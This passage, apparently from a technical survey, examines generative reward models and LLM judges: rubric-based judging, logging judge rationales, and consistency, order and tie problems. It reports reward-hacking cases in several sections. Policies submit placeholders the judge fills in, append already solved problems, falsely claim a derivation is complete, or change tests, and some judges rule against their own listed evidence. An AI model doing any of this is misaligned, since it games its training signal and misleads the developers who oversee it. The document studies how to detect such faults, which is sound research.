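In this method, the rubric helps explain why the model has its preferences, but any particular score is as unexplained as a score from any other scalar model.

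### Rubrics written for each prompt

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8B models trained in alternation. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other, the judge, uses it to compare two answers. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The judge gets the same reward, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion before its verdict.

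In one test, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. The rubric's first rule requires the answer to directly address thumb wars. One answer discusses armed conflict instead, so the judge rejects it. JudgeLRM, an older judge without a rubric, prefers that answer because it is detailed.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across ten tests, compared with 61.7% for the better 7B version of RM-R1 and 74.0% for the better 32B version. The same 8B model averaged only 58.9% when the researchers just prompted it to write and apply a rubric, so having a rubric was not enough. Checking the criteria explicitly also seems to help. Without the bonus for addressing each one, the average fell to 72.6%, and accuracy on precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. But when five judgments were combined by vote, the bonus added only 0.7 points to the average.

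The rubric writer can't tailor its criteria to favor one answer, because it never sees the answers. But its reward depends only on the final verdict, so it can still be rewarded for a superficial criterion, as with EnGRICH's key points.

*RubricBench* measures how much the quality of the criteria matters. People wrote yes-or-no criteria for 1,147 prompts without seeing the answers. The researchers then tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric.

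| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Reasoning didn't make up for missing criteria. The 32B version of RM-R1 scored 44.6%, while three scalar models scored 47% to 50%. The researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so these scores understate how well judges do on ordinary requests without a human rubric. The gap between human and generated rubrics is more informative because the judge and the answers stay the same. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human one.

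Newer methods may have narrowed this gap. According to Tkachenko and colleagues, scores based on Rubricon's rubrics agree with scores based on expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing method do.

### Does reasoning change the item verdicts?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three reasoning judges, from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 families, with two classifiers that output only probabilities, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. All five received identical criteria and assessed about 5,000 pairs, each made up of one text and one criterion, from nine sets that people had already labeled.

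Comparing each classifier with each judge on each set gives 27 comparisons per classifier. Jev was significantly more accurate than the judge in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. Giving the judges more reasoning effort didn't change the overall results.

The classifiers and the reasoning judges also made many of the same mistakes. The researchers checked the three judges on 84 of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales, and 96% of the 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. This suggests that the judges' written reasons may not have produced these verdicts, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't run the judges with reasoning turned off.

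Shared mistakes can also come from the rubric. On essays by language learners, human raters gave one of the top two grades in 36% of cases, while Jev and the reasoning judges each did so in at most about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the Decider matched the human raters' grades about as often as they matched one another's, so the rubric's wording can't be the whole explanation.

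*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

### Changing the criterion

If the rubric determines the score, reversing a criterion should usually reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on health conversations without changing the conversation or the answer. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

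Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. If a criterion changes from "recommends seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. The judge was also a small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B. Still, a classifier that read only the criteria could predict this judge's verdicts better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would explain part of this, but the judge may also have been reacting to the criterion's wording without properly checking the answer.

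Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran the opposite test on newer judges, making a change that should have had no effect. They reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and left the descriptions alone. They then converted the scores back:

converted score = 6 − score on the reversed scale

Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and measured

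deficit = agreement between the two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed scales

On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time when nothing changed and 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, had a deficit of 4.2 points on the same summaries. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold in 30 of 35 cases. GPT-5.4's deficits ranged from 0 to about 16 points, compared with 7 to 27 for the older GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning may help a judge follow the descriptions, but we can't be sure because these models differ in too many other ways.

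*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift with the other criteria it considers at the same time, even though the answer stays the same. In the condolence example, adding a criterion about spelling could change the verdict on sincerity. Judging each criterion separately avoids this.

### What each part makes readable

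The rubric lists what should count, and the rationale is the judge's written account of how it applied the rubric. They expose different errors, as two cases from *RubricBench* illustrate.

In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. Answer A asks for the rate, while Answer B assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. A model-written rubric checks the calculation instead, so the judge chooses B. The judge applied the criterion it was given, but that criterion was wrong, and a developer could have noticed this before any scoring.

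In the other case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that Answer B failed this requirement, but chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. The rubric was sound, and only the rationale shows that the judge treated a requirement as optional.

Newer models also give rulings that don't match the evidence they have written down. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and they were allowed to rule that the evidence conflicted. On claims where it did conflict, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 ruled for one side 33 times, and in 23 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other.

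Such overrides are possible whenever the judge gives the overall verdict itself. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a judge's scores on individual criteria explained 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a 32B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If a program adds up the scores on the criteria instead, they determine the reward exactly.

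The verdict on each rubric item can still be wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system called RULERS that makes the judge cite evidence for each verdict, much as Proof-Before-Preference does. A reader can then compare the quotation with both the criterion and the answer. But an answer can satisfy the wording of a criterion and defeat its purpose. *PReMISE* (2026) looks for this failure by having an attacker read the rubric and write answers to exploit it. For example, a condolence note could pass "offers specific help" by offering to take over the colleague's job. Even if the judge quoted the note accurately and the score was calculated correctly, a person would still have to notice that the offer is cruel.

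## Can logged rationales reveal reward errors during training?

Many of the tests described so far used answers that researchers had chosen in advance. During a training run, a developer can instead use a record of every answer the judge scored and every reason it wrote, but this record is too long for anyone to read in full. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that recorded 251,906 answers in only 40 steps. Reading one answer a minute for eight hours a day would take a person about 525 days. Developers therefore have to count, search and sample, and some reward errors are much easier to find this way than others.

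### What to record

For each reward, a useful log contains the prompt, the answers in the order the judge received them, the rationale, the extracted score, the judge's version and the training step. The version should cover the judge's instructions and rubric as well as its weights, since changing any of these can change the rationale. The log should also keep the judge's raw output so that a developer can check the extracted score against it.

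The judge's score may be only part of the reward. When Raj and colleagues trained a policy against a judge, they also rewarded writing in the right script, penalized repetition and adjusted the reward for the length of the policy's reasoning. Unless the log records each term separately, a developer may search the judge's rationale for the cause of a reward that came from another term.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a general procedure for studying such records in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, though they wrote it for logs of AI agents and chatbots rather than reward models. One of their preparation steps is to remove incomplete runs, but incomplete outputs should stay in a reward log because one fault developers look for is a judge running out of space before it gives a verdict.

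### Sorting reasons into categories

The next step is to read a few hundred rationales and list the kinds of reasons that appear, such as correctness, completeness, format and tone. The list should also include the flaws that grew during outcome-only training, including one-sided praise. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining each category with examples and adding an "other" category, which can reveal reasons nobody expected.

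A language model can then sort the rest. Searching for keywords takes less compute but misses many cases. When Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused a task, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found only a few cases because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers suggest having the sorting model explain its choice first and cite the relevant passage, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

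If the developer knows what is wrong with an answer, the categories can also record whether the judge found the error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. A rationale passes if it identifies that error, and fails if it only calls the other answer better or cites a different error. Ordinary training pairs have no planted errors, so this works best on a small set of test pairs that the judge scores alongside the real ones.

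The sorting model also makes mistakes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had a second model from another company re-sort 300 explanations, and the two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that the categories were clear enough for two models to apply them in much the same way, but both could still differ from a person. Results from a small sample can also be too optimistic. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

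*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared automated sorting with human labels for four kinds of flaw in records of AI agents. Depending on the flaw, GPT-5.4 found 25% to 93% of the cases that people had identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 17% to 45%. Rationales are shorter than agent records and probably easier to sort, but a developer would need to check that they are.

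### Following the shares over time

Suppose a developer samples 400 rationales for high-scoring answers at each of three points in training and sorts them by their main reason. The numbers are invented.

| Main reason given | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with evidence | 46% | 44% | 31% |
| Complete | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Format or style | 8% | 10% | 26% |
| Other | 16% | 17% | 16% |

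At this sample size, the margin of error is about 3 points for a share of 8% and about 4 points for 26%, so sampling error doesn't explain the rise in format. If the judge has not changed since step 0, the rise must come from the policy's answers, which now contain more formatting for the judge to praise. If the developer has updated the judge, the new version may write its rationales differently. Running each version on the same few hundred old answers would distinguish these explanations.

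The rise is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the reward is faulty. The policy may have written unreadable tables before and since learned to write good ones.

The best controlled test of this kind of monitoring did not use rationales. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge's reward by adding 0.5 whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they knew both parts of the reward, they could date the start of reward hacking to the point where the extra reward and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both clearly risen. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps, so a developer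 who checks only every few hundred steps may find the problem long after it is established.

The team then gave a language model agent the prompts, rubrics, answers, total scores and step numbers. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut might be, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it began. The best version found the shortcut in all six runs and estimated its starting point with an error of 4 to 82 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the shortcut in three of the six runs. Each run contained one planted bias, so the results don't show how well the agent would separate several biases or how often it would raise a false alarm in a run with no bias.

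### Choosing what people read

Someone still has to read part of the log, and a random sample would mostly contain ordinary cases. The highest-scoring answers are worth reading because training reinforces them most. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading cases near a threshold and cases whose scores vary a lot between attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another useful check, in which developers training a coding model looked for identical or very similar pieces of code that had received different grades. At least one of those grades is likely to be wrong, and developers can find these cases without knowing which one it is.

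Readers should also see some cases that the automated sorting did not flag. Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged records separately, then weighted the results by the size of each group. Suppose a sorting model flags 500 of 10,000 rationales for rewarding format, and people read 100 from each group. They agree with 80 of the flags and find 2 cases among the unflagged ones. The estimated number of real cases is

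0.80 × 500 + 0.02 × 9,500 = 400 + 190 = 590

The sorting model therefore found about 400 of 590 cases, or 68%. The estimate of 190 missed cases is rough because it rests on only two examples, but the developer wouldn't have known about the missed cases without reading some unflagged rationales.

Several tools automate parts of this work. One is *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), which groups a judge's written critiques into recurring issues and shows how common each issue is. A user can click through from an issue to the individual critiques and answers. For example, the tool flagged calculation errors in 13.2% of the Mixtral 8x7B model's answers to grade-school math problems. In a study with 12 practitioners and researchers, users found it helpful for spotting common failures but were less sure they could trust the issues it reported.

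CLEAR looks for faults in the model being judged, so it leaves out answers with a perfect score when it creates its list of issues. A developer using it to audit a reward would need to include those answers, because a policy exploits undeserved praise, which would appear in the rationales for perfect scores.

Two other tools analyze records of AI agents. *Insights Generator* (2026) summarizes patterns across a collection of records, and *Hodoscope* (2026) groups similar actions and compares how common they are under two conditions. Using Hodoscope to compare ordinary coding tasks with impossible ones revealed several ways of cheating, including changing the tests, without anyone specifying what to look for. Researchers could compare rationales from early and late in training in the same way, but neither tool's published evaluation covers a reward model.

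### How developers have found faulty rewards

Published cases in which a judge's written reasons exposed a faulty reward are hard to find. Developers usually report noticing something strange in the policy's answers or scores.

The closest case comes from *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trained a model to propose scientific ideas. A judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit a placeholder like "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea, found that it matched the abstract and gave full reward. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the fault by reading samples with full reward. The placeholder was visible in the answer, though the judge's text would help explain why it received full reward.

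In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy added an unrelated, already solved math problem to the end of its answer. The generative reward model graded that problem instead of the assigned one and gave perfect scores, while the policy's accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A rationale about the wrong problem should be easy to detect, even with a program that only checks whether the numbers in the rationale appear in the prompt.

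*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault, found without any rationales. The judge returned only true or false for each criterion in a rubric. When one prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy didn't provide it but wrote that it was complete, clearly labeled and at least 7,000 words long, and received a perfect score. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for mere claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In another run, the policy was rewarded for outlines that lacked the required content, which a search for such claims could easily have missed.

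OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fourth case, which began with complaints about goblins. The company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored answers that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This comparison requires only answers and scores, so it would work for any kind of reward model.

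In all four cases, the answers and scores were enough to reveal the fault. Written reasons might have revealed it sooner or made the cause clearer, but the published accounts include no test of this.

### A judge-trained policy for Indian languages

Raj and colleagues at Gnani.AI give an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong when a generative judge guides training. They trained a judge with 26 billion parameters to read two answers, reason about them, score each one's helpfulness and rank them. They then used the judge to train a policy that works in English and several Indian languages. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with its neighbors in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The company did not release this version of the policy.

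Training against the judge raised the policy's score on a coding benchmark by 13.2 points and on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 8.8. It also had several side effects.

| Side effect | How the team found it | Could the judge's text have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy wrapped short answers in full sentences | Scores on question-answering tests fell by 24 to 38 points, though the right words were still there about as often | Perhaps, as praise for fuller answers |
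| It wrote in the wrong language | The share of translations into English that used the English alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5% | Only if the judge had scored similar requests |
| Its reasoning disappeared in one version | The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero | No, because the judge never saw the reasoning |

The first two problems appeared on tests that the judge didn't score during training. Raj and colleagues think the policy had learned a conversational style from open-ended requests and carried it over to questions that needed only a few words. The judge may have been right to prefer fuller answers to the open-ended requests. If so, even someone who read its rationales perfectly would have found no error.

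The third problem came from a reward for short reasoning, which the team had added because the length of the policy's reasoning was drifting. The judge saw only the final answers, and the scores it gave rose as the reasoning disappeared. Rewarding a target length instead still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on AIME, a math competition, by more than 25 points. The team ended up penalizing only reasoning that went over a generous limit. No rationale could have revealed any of this, and the team found it by charting reasoning length.

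When the team limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, the judge's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% because some outputs ended before the verdict. A program can detect this fault in the logs by counting outputs without a verdict.

Logs of the judge alone would also not have shown that an attempt to mix in other rewards had failed. The team planned for 30% of the prompts to be math and multiple-choice questions with a right-or-wrong reward. But the system discarded 35% to 49% of the groups of answers to these questions because the answers within each discarded group had all earned the same reward. This reduced the real share to about 20%. The team didn't notice at first because its monitor covered only the prompts scored by the judge.

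### Which errors leave a trace

| Error | What the log contains | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards a bad criterion and mentions it | The criterion, in the rationale | Sort the reasons into categories |
| The judge gets a fact about the answer wrong | A claim that conflicts with the answer | Check the claim against the answer |
| The program extracts the wrong score, or there is no verdict | A raw output that doesn't match the score | Run the extraction again and count failures |
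| The rubric leaves out something important | Correct verdicts on the criteria it does contain | Grade some answers without the rubric |
| The judge responds to a cue it doesn't mention | Answers and scores, but no stated reason | Change the cue and run the judge again |
| The fault lies in something the judge can't see | Nothing in the rationale | Measure it separately |

A judge's factual mistakes can be found only by comparing its rationale with the answer. A program can easily check a claim that an answer has fewer than 100 words, but checking a claim that a proof skips a step may require an expert.

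An incomplete rubric can be harder to notice, because each recorded verdict may be right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even with stronger judges, policies learned to write responses that included more of what the rubrics required but were less factually correct, less concise and worse overall.

### Searching the text and swapping the cue

Searching logged rationales won't reveal a cue that the judge uses but never mentions. Suppose a judge has compared 10,000 pairs in which one answer ends with "I have double-checked this." The line decides 30% of the verdicts, always in favor of the answer that contains it. The judge never mentions the line, much as GPT-4o never mentioned dates, so a developer who searches all 10,000 rationales for it finds nothing.

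If the judge had mentioned the line in even 0.03% of its rationales, the search would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. The search therefore shows that the judge almost never mentions the line, but not whether the line affects its verdicts.

Now the developer draws 200 of the pairs at random, moves the line from one answer to the other and runs the judge again. About 60 verdicts should change. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

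1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points, so the estimate will usually fall between 24% and 36%. Two hundred new judgments reveal an effect that 10,000 stored explanations do not. This assumes that the judge would otherwise repeat its verdicts, which the developer can check by running the same pairs again unchanged.

The log contains a clue in its verdicts, not its reasons. If the line has no connection with quality, the answer containing it wins the 30% of comparisons that the line decides and half of the other 70%, which makes 65%. That is 6,500 wins in 10,000 comparisons, far too many to be chance. But policies might also add such a line more often to answers they have actually checked, and those answers might be better. Comparing recorded scores, as OpenAI did with goblins, can't separate these explanations, but moving the line can because the rest of each answer stays the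 same.

The re-test covers only one cue at a time, so ten suspected cues would take 2,000 new judgments. It can also miss small effects. If the closing line changed only 1% of verdicts, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no change in 200 pairs. A cue such as length is harder to swap than a closing line, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

### What a scalar model allows by comparison

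A developer using a scalar reward model can do much of this too. A log of prompts, answers and scores is enough to follow how answers change during training, read the highest-scoring ones and compare scores with and without a feature. Swapping a cue is simpler, since a scalar model normally gives the same text the same score each time. Comparing scores before and after the swap can also reveal a small effect, such as the closing line adding 0.1 to an answer's score but rarely changing which answer wins.

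The scalar model gives no reasons for its scores, so the developer, or another language model, has to guess what to test from the answers alone. With a generative judge, if praise for formatting suddenly rises, the developer can remove the formatting from 200 answers and score them again. A false claim about an answer is evidence of an error even without a re-test. Rationales are therefore useful for deciding what to check, especially when a fault has just begun and the policy's answers still look normal. They don't help with a cue the judge never mentions, such as the closing line, and the developer is then in much the same position as with a scalar model.

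## How noisy is a score read from text?

A scalar reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, but a generative judge's score may vary because it samples a new rationale each time. The judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first, its whole-number scores often tie, and some of its outputs contain no usable verdict.

### Asking the same judge twice

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each on identical prompts. On MT-Bench conversations, where the judge picks one of two models or declares a tie, Qwen3-32B was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. All three judges were more consistent on the simpler task of deciding whether a summary contradicts its article.

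Judges are much less consistent on some pairs than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict, but the median was about 5%, and 28% of the pairs were above 20%. At 20%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of this instability comes from order. The pairs were also close in quality by design, which makes judging harder, but a policy's answers to one prompt are often close too.

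Small changes in scores matter most when answers have similar scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, but the same versions came top all three times for only 41% of the tables.

GRPO can magnify this noise. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the judge gives 15 of them an 8 and one, by chance, a 7. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26, so training pushes hard against an answer that is as good as the rest.

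Developers can turn sampling off, so that the judge always picks its most probable next token. Yagubyan found that this reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. It can also lower accuracy. On the summary task, Qwen3 scored 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% with a majority vote over three sampled runs, and Llama 3.1 scored 58.4% and 61.4%. Three runs are too few for a stable majority, since Yagubyan's judges needed 11 votes on average to match their own 50-run majority 95% of the time.

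### Swapping the two answers

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether the order in which a model sees two proposals changes its verdict. They used 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was nearly identical but had a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of all judgments, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair judged correctly in only one order counts as half right in the first figure, so the verdict changed with the order for about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for some models, so order probably changes the verdict less often on ordinary pairs.

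The rationales can flip along with the verdicts. In one case, a judge wrote that leaving certain failures out of the results "raises a red flag". With the order reversed, it wrote that the same choice addressed the issue "perfectly". Someone who read only one of these rationales would have no reason to suspect that order had affected the verdict.

Judges trained as reward models have the same problem. Xu and colleagues, who developed Rubric-ARM, tested several with the answers in one order and then the other. On PPE's instruction-following pairs, the 7B version of RRM was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. With mixed orders, it scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Across six tests, the average difference between the two orders was about 22 points for RRM, 5 and 6 points for two 7B versions of RM-R1, and 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM.

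It's unclear whether reasoning reduces or increases order effects. Ebadian and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helped judges reach the correct verdict in both orders. But *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that swapping the options in two-option questions changed a 9B model's answers 40% to 67% of the time with reasoning on and 18% to 27% of the time with it off. That model was answering questions about social groups, not judging answers.

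Whitehouse and colleagues tried to train order effects out of J1 with a "verdict consistency reward". The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns

R = 1 if both verdicts are right, 0 otherwise

A judge that always chose the first answer would get half the maximum under an ordinary reward for correct verdicts, but nothing under this one. The table shows results on PPE Correctness with sampling turned off. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it can't flip its verdict when the answers are swapped, but it can give both the same score.

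| Judge | Flips or ties (%) | Right in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training, pairwise | 44.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, ordinary reward | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 9.4 | 53.8 |
| J1 70B, pairwise, ordinary reward | 21.9 | 61.2 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 13.7 | 65.0 |

The consistency reward reduced flips by 8.1 points, but the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by only 4.8 points. The share judged incorrectly in both orders also rose, from about 24% to 27%. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed, so the reward mostly made the judge more consistent, in its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

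Other training methods have also reduced order effects. *ReflectRM* (2026) reports a gain of 10.2 points in accuracy when a judgment must be right in both orders, compared with 3.7 points in ordinary accuracy. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) at first favored the second answer, and reinforcement learning brought its choices close to an even split. Many verdicts could still depend on order, though, because a bias toward the first answer in some cases can offset a bias toward the second in others.

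### When scores tie

Pointwise judging avoids order effects between answers, but every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested was 4 to 19 points less accurate when it scored proposals separately. The order of the rubric can also affect the result. Reordering it changed which answer GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026).

Ties can be very common. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, which left half of the pairs tied. When the same judge ranked the descriptions as a group, only 2.7% of pairs tied. This judge was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, because its scores bunched at the extremes.

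The policy can still learn from a group with many ties. If eight of 16 answers get an 8 and eight get a 9, 56 of the 120 possible pairs are tied, but GRPO still favors the higher-scoring half. But if all 16 get an 8, every advantage is zero. Adding a second reward doesn't restore the judge's contribution. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a judge's score combined with a reward for successful execution. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, only the execution reward affects the ranking.

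As one remedy, *AffectOmni* (2026) shows the judge the whole group and requires it to score the answers relative to one another. But a tie may be the right verdict. Yagubyan's judges kept choosing winners even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, scoring and ranking were both close to chance when two descriptions were almost equally good. Forcing a judge to break such ties creates random differences, which GRPO then magnifies.

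Averaging several scores also breaks ties. For the pointwise 70B version of J1, averaging 32 scores raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. Choosing at random in the 13.7% of pairs that were tied would have added about 7 points, so most of this gain may come from having fewer ties.

### Outputs without a verdict

Before reinforcement learning, 5% to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs in the Meta and Yale experiment had no valid score, so a program couldn't extract a reward from them. A judge can also refuse to answer, as Claude Fable 5 did on 7.8% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*. It was right in both orders on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but on only 73.5% of all pairs if refusals count as errors.

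If the training system gives the answer a reward of zero in these cases, it penalizes the policy for the judge's failure. If long answers cause more failures, the policy will also learn to write shorter ones, regardless of what the judge writes about length in its rationales. Rerunning the judge avoids this but takes more computing.

Developers can also train the judge to follow the format, although Whitehouse and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they added a format reward to J1's training.

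### Which rationale explains an average?

Averaging over many rationales makes the reward more stable, but harder to explain. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a problem asks for the equation of the line x = 8 + 2t, y = −1 + 3t in the form y = mx + b. The correct answer is y = (3/2)x − 13, but the solution under review has −23/2 instead of −13 because of an arithmetic mistake. The printed rationale includes the correction to −13 and ends with "No", but it doesn't by itself explain the reward of 0.438, which is an average over 32 rationales.

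If each rationale led to a probability of "Yes" close to 0 or 1, about 14 of the 32 led to a "Yes" for the wrong solution, since 14/32 = 0.4375. The printed rationale is sound, but it doesn't explain why the reward is 0.438 and not close to 0, and a rationale that led to a "Yes" wouldn't explain it either. To understand the reward, a reader would need to know how the 32 verdicts were split and see at least one rationale for "Yes" and one for "No".

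The average is still noisy. With a 14-to-18 split, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.4375 × 0.5625 / 32) ≈ 0.17

so another 32 rationales could easily give 0.3 or 0.6. Using one rationale would give the reader a single text that led to the reward, but in this case the reward would be close to 0 or close to 1 depending on which rationale the judge happened to write.

### A scalar head that trains the reasoning

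Another way to avoid coarse scores is to have the judge write its reasoning and let a scalar head produce the number. Ankner and colleagues did this with critiques, but their model learned to write critiques by imitation. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, instead trained the reasoning to help the scalar head. In their model, LatentRM, a generator reads a request and several answers, then writes a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a score from 0.0 to 10.0. A second network reads all of this and gives each answer a reward. The two networks train together to maximize

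average of log p(y | x, z), with z sampled from the generator

Here x is the request and answers, z is the generator's text, and y is the correct ranking. The generator learns to write reasoning that makes the second network assign high probability to the correct ranking, and the second network learns to use that reasoning better.

Suppose A is the better of two answers. Given one rationale, the second network assigns A a 90% chance of winning, and given another, 50%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −0.69, and their average is −0.40, so the first rationale has an advantage of +0.29 and the second −0.29. Rationales in the wrong format get an advantage 1 point below the lowest advantage among the valid rationales.

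Lee and colleagues compared four reward models built on the same 4B Qwen model and trained on the same data. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is 1 if a model orders the answers perfectly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one. The figures are averages over five domains.

| Reward model | Rank correlation on familiar data | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 0.611 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
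| Scalar | 0.718 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Scalar head with separately trained reasoning | 0.756 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.759 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement over the generative model comes from adding a scalar head that reads the reasoning. Training the reasoning to help the head adds only 0.003 to the rank correlation, which could be chance because each model was trained only once. A language model judge preferred the policy trained with LatentRM over the one trained with the scalar model 58.5% of the time, but over the one trained with the generative model only 51.5% of the time.

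However, the second network doesn't take the reward from the written score. It computes the reward from its hidden states, the internal numbers it produces while reading, just before each written score. The written scores might be 6.5 for A and 7.0 for B while the network gives A the higher reward. Lee and colleagues found that when the written scores ranked the answers wrongly, the network often ranked them correctly. They take this as evidence that it uses the reasoning and doesn't just repeat the scores. This helps accuracy, but in the example, a reader of the text would think that training had favored B. A program can flag these disagreements by comparing the two rankings, but the text doesn't show why they differ.

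### Random errors and repeated errors

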